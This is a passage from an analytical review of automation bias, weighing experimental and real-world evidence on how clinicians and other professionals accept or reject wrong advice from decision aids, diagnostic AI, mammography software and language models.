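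The difference was largest for the cancers that the software had left unmarked:

| Share of correct decisions | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with the software were less willing to recall anybody, even women whose cancers it had marked correctly. Part of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers may therefore exist only because that group happened to contain more reluctant readers. If the 9-point gap for correctly marked cancers measures that difference in reluctance, subtracting it leaves about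 16 points. This correction is rough, since the 9-point gap is small enough to be chance.

Undetectable cancers do not explain the difference. Six experienced readers examined the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable. Without those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

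The readers had some reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had included between 6 and 11 unmarked normal cases but only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers had disguised the change, and many readers did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the marks were more useful than before. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of marks could be rational. But the software's makers designed it to show readers where to look, not to confirm that a case was normal. The researchers had also told readers to examine the films before looking at the software's output.

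A reader could miss an unmarked cancer in two ways. She might stop searching early because the software had found nothing, or she might see a suspicious area and decide it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues thought both probably happened. A design that made her search the film before seeing the software's marks would help with the first problem but might not prevent the second.

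The original trial's average also hid both benefits and harms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the trial's data found that whether the software helped or harmed depended on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe a similar pattern in research on such tools, in which readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the software fails.

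### Alerts in prescribing software

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is stronger evidence that an aid can cause errors, because it assigned conditions at random and compared each student's performance across them. Faulty software raised the rate of omission errors by about 29 percentage points and the rate of commission errors by about 57. When the software worked, however, students missed only 8.3% of the dangerous prescriptions, compared with about half without it.

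For every 100 patients, working software prevented about 43 errors of the two kinds, and faulty software added about 86. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and students' reactions stay the same, the software does more good than harm unless it is faulty for more than about a third of patients. This threshold is probably too low for a real product, because the faulty version made two mistakes for every patient, missing a dangerous medicine and warning about a safe one.

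The students also ignored some correct alerts. When the software was working, it had warned them about every dangerous prescription that got through. They often justified overriding a correct alert by naming the condition the medicine was meant to treat, or by noting that the patient already took it. So part of their difficulty was telling correct alerts from incorrect ones.

Lyell and colleagues expected a heavier workload to increase automation bias. They asked students to prescribe for either simple patients, with six pieces of relevant information and three medicines, or complex ones, with 17 pieces and eight medicines. They also interrupted some of the tasks with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected the errors students made when the software was faulty. But the complex patients may not have been much harder, since without the software students missed 48.3% of the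 dangerous prescriptions for them and 45.8% for the simple patients. The interruptions may also have been too mild, because a half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed students where they had stopped. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that workload does not affect automation bias.

### What the reviews found

Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from health care and other fields. Most of the research showed that people performed better overall with decision support, but the reviewers argued that evaluators often overlooked the new errors it introduced. They pooled results from only four health care studies to estimate that wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with no decision support.

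An increase of 26% means that people who would make 20 errors in 100 cases on their own would make about 25 after wrong advice. In the prescribing experiment, commission errors rose almost ninefold. Much of the difference comes from the baseline error rate. Students working alone rarely withheld a safe medicine, so their errors could multiply many times, whereas people who are already wrong half the time can at most double their errors. The pooled figure supports the claim that wrong advice does harm, but it poorly predicts how much harm a particular product will do.

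PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites another finding from the same review, that clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. This range is also hard to apply elsewhere without knowing how often the advice was wrong and how often the clinicians were initially right.

In 2017, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed whether automation bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. Researchers had already found the bias in people with a single task, including radiologists reading mammograms, and three of the four studies behind Goddard and colleagues' pooled estimate involved a single task. Most human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, still thought the bias occurred only during multitasking. The flight experiment fits their view, since the students had to keep steering while they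 watched the gauges.

Lyell and Coiera proposed that the difficulty of checking a system's output matters more than the number of tasks a person has. On their account, a person with one task can over-rely on a system if its output is hard enough to check, and the demands of simultaneous tasks add up. This would explain why some single tasks produce the bias and others do not. It would also mean that designers who can't reduce the user's workload could still help by putting the evidence next to the recommendation.

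However, the proposal is hard to test unless researchers measure the difficulty of checking separately from the errors. Otherwise they could describe any task in which people over-rely as hard to verify. Checking an instruction in the flight task took only a glance at another part of the same screen, yet students followed most of the wrong instructions. Steering may have made even that glance hard to spare, but the experiment can't show this because it did not vary the steering. The prescribing experiment did vary the amount of information to check, but not by enough to settle whether the proposal is right.

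### Advice to public officials

The experiments in cockpits and clinics compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, so they could not show whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in experiments on public-sector decisions. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, and the prediction contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

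A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype they already hold.

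These results contradict the earlier experiments less directly than they may seem to. Even if people follow wrong advice from a machine and a human expert equally often, that advice still makes their decisions worse than having none. The teacher experiments also showed participants the prediction and the conflicting evidence together, so they tested for commission errors, in which people accept bad advice. This left untested whether people stop looking for problems when a machine is supposed to be monitoring for them, as the flight students and mammogram readers apparently did.

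How much people defer to software may also depend on the kind of decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as competing tendencies, and identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which will dominate. People may let a computer monitor gauges but doubt that it can judge a teacher. If so, a public body cannot assume that its staff will defer to software as much as pilots did.

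When a public body relies on its staff to catch an algorithm's mistakes, selective adherence can also leave some groups with more uncorrected errors than others. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 minority teachers and 100 others, and officials correct 40 of the first group's predictions and 60 of the second's. They have corrected half the errors overall, but the minority teachers are left with 60 wrong predictions and the others with 40. The officials' corrections created this disparity, and an evaluation that reported only their average correction rate would miss it.

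### Time pressure, workload and experience

The cockpit, mammography and prescribing experiments showed that when an aid fails, people can do worse on those cases than they would with no aid, even if the aid improves their performance overall. The findings are less consistent about what makes the effect stronger.

The findings on workload conflict partly because researchers have meant different things by a complex task. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system for faults. People did worse when they saw raw numbers and had to remember the critical values than when the gauges had their danger zones marked. In a later experiment with general practitioners, Goddard and colleagues instead used cases that other practitioners had rated for difficulty. Harder cases lowered the doctors' accuracy when they worked alone but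 had no effect on commission errors. So a heavy load on memory may weaken monitoring, while a difficult medical case doesn't necessarily make a doctor more likely to accept wrong advice.

The evidence on time pressure is similarly mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure may have increased over-reliance, but Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when pressed for time. Both results are plausible, because a hurried person has less time to check a recommendation but also less time to read it, and may find it quicker to trust her own first impression. None of the three main experiments varied how much time people had.

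Professional experience does not make people immune to automation bias, since the pilots shut down a working engine and all the mammogram readers worked in breast screening. These experiments can't show whether experience reduces the bias, because the flight and prescribing experiments used only students and the mammography study did not compare experienced readers with beginners. Lyell and colleagues expected the effect to vary with experience but left the question to later research.

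Experience with a particular system may increase the bias if the system is usually right. Lyell and colleagues cite Bailey and Scerbo's work as evidence that highly accurate automation makes people more likely to over-rely on it and less able to catch its remaining failures. Better software can still reduce the total number of errors. If a system makes 100 mistakes and users catch half, 50 get through. If an improved version makes 20, only 20 get through, even if users no longer catch any.

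## Experiments with AI diagnosis tools and chatbots

Prescribing alerts and marks on a mammogram draw a clinician's attention to a possible problem, while newer AI tools usually propose an answer, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a dose. Experiments on how readily clinicians accept a wrong answer have produced very different results. In one, inexperienced radiologists got four out of five cases wrong when the software suggested an incorrect answer. In another, intensive care doctors blocked five out of six unsafe doses.

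### Radiologists and radiographers

The radiologists' result comes from the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of the last 40 suggested ratings were wrong. Inexperienced readers were about 60 percentage points less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, and very experienced readers about 37 points less accurate. Even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

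Those gaps are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of the right ones. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gaps don't show how large each effect was. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Only the 40-point drop would count as automation bias, though that would still be a large effect. The effect would be small only if the readers would have misrated most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway.

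The researchers simulated the AI, so its mistakes may not have followed a pattern that readers could learn. Users of a real product may learn, for example, to distrust it on poor-quality images.

The software's 30% error rate also limits what we can infer from the experiment. At the accuracies that Dratsch and colleagues measured, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of mammograms right with software that errs in 30% of cases, but 78.5% with software that errs in 2%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many extra errors a good product would cause in a year. It may even understate how readily people would follow each wrong suggestion from such a product, because frequent mistakes make people wary.

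*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the unaided baseline that the mammogram experiment lacked. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI. On half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a funnel-shaped widening at the start of a small vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

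The results varied with experience in the same way as in the mammogram experiment, but each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting or sceptical person could have produced much of the difference. The experiment also tested only false alarms. A very experienced reader who can dismiss a harmless widening marked by the AI may still miss a real aneurysm that the AI left unmarked.

Rainey and colleagues found smaller effects among radiographers. Their AI had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a hospital, so participants saw many real errors. In one case, the AI classified an abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before they saw its output to 49.4% afterwards, and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups' accuracy rose by about 13 to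 15 percentage points. Students were also more likely than qualified radiographers to report that the AI's output had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%).

Unlike the mammogram readers, the radiographers had to commit to an answer before they saw any AI output, which probably made them less willing to change their minds. The experiment was an imperfect test of professional skill, because each participant judged only three examinations and more than two fifths used a mobile phone. Their initial answers to a yes-or-no question were right 52% of the time, little better than guessing. The difference in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that experience protects people.

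People who change an answer after using an AI tool are not always deferring to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons that radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, gave for changing their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some who changed a rating said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Those who changed only their confidence in a rating mostly gave trust in the AI as the reason. A resident who trusts the AI in this way may become more confident in a wrong rating without looking at the image again.

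AI can also change how people read every image, including those it gets right. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists with AI support spent an average of 13 seconds on an examination instead of 21. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell by 7%, while their specificity, the share of healthy women they cleared, rose by 28%. They may have searched less carefully because they relied on the AI, or they may have become less inclined to flag anyone, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if they searched just as carefully. These averages are consistent with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

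### Pathologists under time pressure

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells more accurately on average with AI. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the AI. With ten seconds per image, the AI reduced the average error from 15.3 points to 12.2.

The results are less favourable for the yes-or-no question that matters to a laboratory, whether at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, experts changed their answer to this question to match the AI's. These changes corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimates can therefore move closer to the truth on average without improving the resulting decisions.

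Wrong advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times each. In those cases, the experts' average error was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude from this that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so much from case to case that an eight-point difference between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance. Their better evidence is that normalised reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference across the 28 experts.

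The statistical model behind the finding of anchoring gave the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. Part of that 0.44 would probably have appeared even if the experts had ignored the AI, because their second estimates and the AI's both track the true share of tumour cells and therefore tend to agree. A third reading without AI would show how much of the apparent influence is real.

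Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. However, only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the study provides better evidence about differences among established pathologists than about beginners.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used a more realistic setting than images on a screen. They put 38 doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses that an AI had supposedly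 recommended and could revise the prescription. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

After each case, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe doses also includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. Both figures are useful because a senior colleague would probably have caught the problem. Doctors would not have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion either.

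Several features of the experiment made unsafe advice easy to reject. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The doctors knew nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time. They had no time limit, and they examined the patient and chose their own doses before seeing the recommendation. The question also prompted them to consider whether the dose was dangerous, and a busy doctor would not normally get such a prompt.

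A doctor can refuse an extreme dose and still raise her own dose toward it, and the share of doses that doctors stopped does not measure this influence. Doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's. The fraction of the distance they moved from their first choice toward the AI's advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Nobody can say how many of these changes were errors, because the best doses for a patient with sepsis are unknown and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

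Nineteen of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked more often at the AI's screen when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look back more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Apparently they recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew, so checking took them almost no effort. They might do worse with an error they could find only by returning to the chart.

Junior doctors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could be chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), and when Festor and colleagues counted those requests, the two groups did about equally well. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse also made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor into accepting the AI's dose. Only two doctors, both junior, gave way. A hospital that wants juniors to use such a tool safely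 therefore has to make sure a senior colleague is available when they ask.

### Advice from language models

A language model can explain its advice fluently and answer follow-up questions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would change their decisions after consulting one. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor who described feeling tired and short of breath after a walk, and answered four multiple-choice questions about the case. For two questions they then saw an answer GPT-4 had produced in advance, and for the other two they could question the model themselves. They could then revise their answers.

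Half of the doctors saw a white man in the patient's role and half saw a Black woman, because the researchers were also looking for racial and gender bias. After the doctors consulted GPT-4, average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. The doctors were willing to change their minds on a model's advice, but the trial cannot show automation bias because the researchers planted no errors in that advice. No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so part of the gain may have come from a second look at the questions.

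The hardest question shows how the same willingness could do harm. At first, only 12% of the doctors correctly chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. During the trial, GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many doctors switched to that answer. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead. Most doctors who received that answer would have had their own mistake confirmed. This would not count as a negative consultation, because their first answer was already wrong, but they would have had less reason to reconsider it.

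Doctors may also ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports another randomised trial, in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those with conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better by adopting all the model's answers, so the main problem in that trial was too little reliance on it. Some may have rejected its advice, and others may never have asked for it in a useful form.

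Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that tests language models as a source of second opinions, summarises several of them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but doctors with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design, and the analysis found a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Such an average also combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can be positive even if clinicians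 catch none of the model's mistakes.

To test whether clinicians catch an AI model's mistakes, researchers have to supply some. Qazi and colleagues did this in a randomised trial of physicians trained in AI literacy, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong advice from the model still misled the physicians, and counts the trial among the smaller studies that show harm. The result is evidence against relying on training alone. It does not show that training is useless, which would have required a comparison with untrained physicians.

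Choudhury and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft the cases and recommendations for their experiment with 68 clinicians, most of them nurses. Participants got feedback after every case but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They rejected 16% of the correct ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may have been slightly higher.

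This result is probably better evidence of how people perform outside their own jobs than of how clinicians perform in theirs. The participants judged a diagnosis from a short written description, which most nurses do not routinely do, and the researchers did not intend to test their skill at it. An online survey company recruited the participants, and nobody independently verified that they were nurses or doctors.

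The same doctors can trust a language model too much on some cases and too little on others. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians using a model that only reasoned in text trusted 67 incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones. They made fewer such mistakes with an agentic model, which can use outside tools and show how it used them, perhaps because they could check its steps. The researchers measured trust, but a physician who distrusts an output may still act on it.

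Most randomised trials of language models in medicine have used written cases that contain all the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial closer to practice, in which an AI listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. The researchers report a sign of over-reliance in this setting too. Advice during the consultation could cause harm that written cases cannot reveal, because a doctor who accepts an early diagnosis may never ask the question that would have ruled it out.

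### Why the results disagree

The experiments that planted or recorded wrong advice differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Participants and task | How often the advice was wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | Inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time, very experienced readers 46% |
| 9 readers looking for aneurysms | 10 of 20 | Inexperienced readers cleared 23% of healthy scans instead of 63%, very experienced readers 63% both times |
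| 94 radiography students and radiographers judging X-rays | 9 of 21 | Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, radiographers' by 4.3 |
| 28 pathology experts estimating tumour cells | About half of the outputs had substantial errors | 38 of all 560 estimates went from right to wrong |
| 38 intensive care doctors prescribing doses | 2 of 6 | Doctors let 17% of unsafe doses through |
| 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, judging diagnoses | 11 of 21 | Participants accepted 50% of wrong recommendations |

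The results in the last column measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. The pathologists' figure covers all the estimates they made with AI, including those where its advice was good, while the 17% for the intensive care doctors covers only unsafe advice.

Participants also differ in how readily they reject advice, good or bad. The intensive care doctors stopped 29% of the safe doses, while the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment rejected 16% of the correct recommendations. Some of the intensive care doctors' resistance to bad advice may therefore be a general reluctance to let a machine treat a patient. They were still better at telling good advice from bad, stopping unsafe doses 54 percentage points more often than safe ones, compared with a 34-point gap between wrong and correct recommendations in the other group. However, extreme doses were probably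 easier to recognise than wrong diagnoses.

#### Experts and laypeople

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, propose that people over-rely on AI mainly when they have no reason to check it. Among studies of explainable AI, which gives reasons for its output, they counted nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the studies that found the bias used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave people with relevant expertise an unfamiliar kind of task. When experts did their own kind of work, three studies found weaker evidence of the bias and four found little or none.

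The pattern is plausible, since a crowd worker earns more by finishing quickly and a doctor faces the consequences of a mistake. But the groups add up to ten studies with evidence of bias, and the survey's list of nine includes one study twice, so the counts are approximate. Counting studies also gives the same weight to a small study that could easily have missed the bias as to a large one. Most of the studies that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

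The mammogram experiment is hard to reconcile with Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation. The radiologists were doing familiar work, yet wrong suggestions affected them more than anyone else in the table. The category "expert" may be too broad, since Ziadeh and Knoche's experts include medical students, and the inexperienced radiologists would count as experts too. But the very experienced radiologists also did badly with wrong suggestions, so neither a familiar task nor long experience is enough to protect people from them.

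Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey tested a system on the experts it was built for. A direct comparison would give crowd workers and specialists the same cases, advice and incentives. Without one, the better evidence on expertise comes from experiments that compared more and less experienced professionals on the same task. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The mammogram, aneurysm and radiography experiments all suggest the same, although some of the groups were very small and the intensive care study found little difference.

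#### How often the advice is wrong

The proportion of wrong advice does not explain the differences between these experiments, because the mammogram readers and the intensive care doctors received similar proportions, 30% and 33%, and reacted very differently. But the proportion does determine how much the bias matters overall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an AI that was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 cases, they had been wrong without the AI and were right with it.

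Even if the pathologists had followed all 120 wrong suggestions, and would have been right each time on their own, the corrections would outnumber the resulting errors by about four to one. Some of the 477 corrections may reflect normal variation between two readings, but unless most of them do, corrections would still outnumber errors. An AI can therefore bring a large overall benefit even when its users are highly susceptible to wrong advice, as long as it is accurate and its errors are not much more harmful than the ones it prevents.

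Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made participants significantly less accurate than they were without it. The factor of ten probably refers to odds, since anyone already right more than 10% of the time cannot become right ten times as often. Ten times the odds would raise a clinician's accuracy from 50% to about 91%. People who gain that much from good advice must accept a great deal of it, which makes them vulnerable to bad advice.

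#### How easy the advice is to check

The results fit how easily people could check the advice better than they fit job titles. An intensive care doctor who has just examined a patient can see at once that a dose is extreme. A mammogram rating is a finer judgement, and a reader may still be unsure which grade is right after looking at the image again. In the experiment with mostly nurses, participants had only a short description of each patient and could not examine anyone or order a test. Liu and colleagues also report that users defer more when output is harder to verify, as Lyell and Coiera proposed for earlier kinds of automation.

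The form of the information may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite research in which people caught more wrong recommendations when the underlying data came in categories, such as high or low, than when it came as numbers on a scale. These comparisons suggest that people catch more errors when advice is easier to check, but they do not establish it, because no experiment in the table varied the ease of checking while keeping the participants and the advice the same. A researcher could do that in the simulated ward by making some unsafe doses only moderately wrong, so that a doctor would have to consult the chart to notice.

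The annotation experiment with 2,784 participants in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the effort of correcting an error matters too, even for someone who could recognise it. Because the researchers assigned conditions at random, this is more direct evidence of a cause than a comparison between separate studies. The same may be true in a clinic, where accepting a recommendation can take one click and overriding it can require a written reason. Two hospitals could then see different rates of automation bias with the same AI and equally skilled staff.

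## Evidence from systems in everyday use

In an experiment, researchers know which advice was wrong and can estimate what people would have done without it. A hospital using the same software usually has neither piece of information, so the evidence from everyday use is indirect. Most of it comes from breast screening results, incident reports and counts of dismissed alerts.

### Why the harm is hard to count

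A hospital may not learn whether a decision was right until long afterwards. If a radiologist wrongly clears a mammogram because the software rated it normal, doctors may find the cancer months later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next appointment. But an interval cancer does not always mean that a radiologist overlooked something. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and radiologists looking at them again saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 such cases and classified eight as missed, 19 as truly negative and 19 as showing minimal signs. Reviewers who know that a cancer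 developed may also find a faint sign more obvious than it was at the time.

For some decisions, no one ever learns the right answer. Women whom a radiologist recalls have further tests, while women she clears generally don't, so a hospital learns much more about its false alarms than about its misses. An employer never sees how the candidates it rejected would have done in the job.

Even when a hospital learns that a clinician followed wrong advice, it cannot tell whether she would have made the same mistake without it. Software can log its advice and the clinician's decision, but the log does not show whether she checked the advice before accepting it. To identify errors, the hospital must also link the log to a diagnosis that may be stored in another record system, and hospitals seldom do this.

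A hospital may not know how often its software is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent test of a sepsis model already in clinical use, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's developer had claimed 0.73 to 0.83. Staff who believed the developer would have trusted the model too much, and they could not have detected the difference from any single patient's case.

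### Computer-aided mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software's rapid spread let researchers compare large numbers of real examinations.

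Seven of 43 facilities in three states adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. The share of healthy women whom their radiologists correctly cleared then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could be chance. The extra false alarms could have been commission errors, in which radiologists recalled women because the software had marked something harmless, or the result of a general increase in caution. The data could not separate the two explanations because they showed which facilities used the software, but not which women had marks on their films.

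A later analysis covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, specificity at the centres that adopted the software fell only from 91.9% to 91.4%, which means five more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and sensitivity did not change. These centres had used the software for more than two years on average, so their radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks. Alternatively, the seven early adopters may have been unusual.

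*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. With the software they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), but no more invasive cancers (2.9 against 3.0).

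The study's best evidence of over-reliance comes from 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, a drop that would be expected if they depended on the software to point out cancers. However, Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup. At the study's overall cancer rate, the 45,990 mammograms that these radiologists read without the software would have included about 230 cancers, so the 89.6% figure reflects only about 24 misses. The radiologists may also have used the software more often for difficult cases.

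### Screening trials with modern AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) gives much stronger evidence about outcomes because it randomly assigned its participants, 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme, to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

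According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The completed trial also counted interval cancers, which would rise if AI-supported readers were missing more dangerous tumours. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, with an uncertainty range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

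These results make it unlikely that over-reliance cancelled out the benefits of AI in this programme. Some doubt remains, because a cancer that radiologists miss at one appointment and find at the next never counts as an interval cancer. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it also rises if radiologists find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the benefit is probably genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

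The totals are much weaker evidence of what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI flags 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. Without the AI, two radiologists catch 66 of the flagged cancers and 8 of the others, 74 in all. With it, radiologists catch 77 and 3, or 80 in all. The programme detects six more cancers, although its readers now miss five that they would have caught alone. The total would also be 80 if they caught 72 and 8, with no sign of over-reliance.

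Data on the software allow a rough estimate of how much harm the MASAI totals could conceal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in a separate group of women, the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied in Sweden, about 0.65 of the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 that radiologists found without AI would have had a lower score. AI-supported radiologists could have missed all of these and still found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 overall if the AI had led them to about two others per 1,000. Some of those misses would be due to the loss of the second reader for examinations with lower scores, rather than to automation bias.

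Another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, prevented over-reliance in the initial readings by hiding the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each examination while the AI assessed it separately. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. The AI could therefore add suspicious cases but could not reassure a radiologist during the initial reading. Karin Dembrower and colleagues found this arrangement superior to conventional reading, so a programme can benefit from AI without showing its output to the first readers. But their results cannot show how those readers would have behaved if they had seen it.

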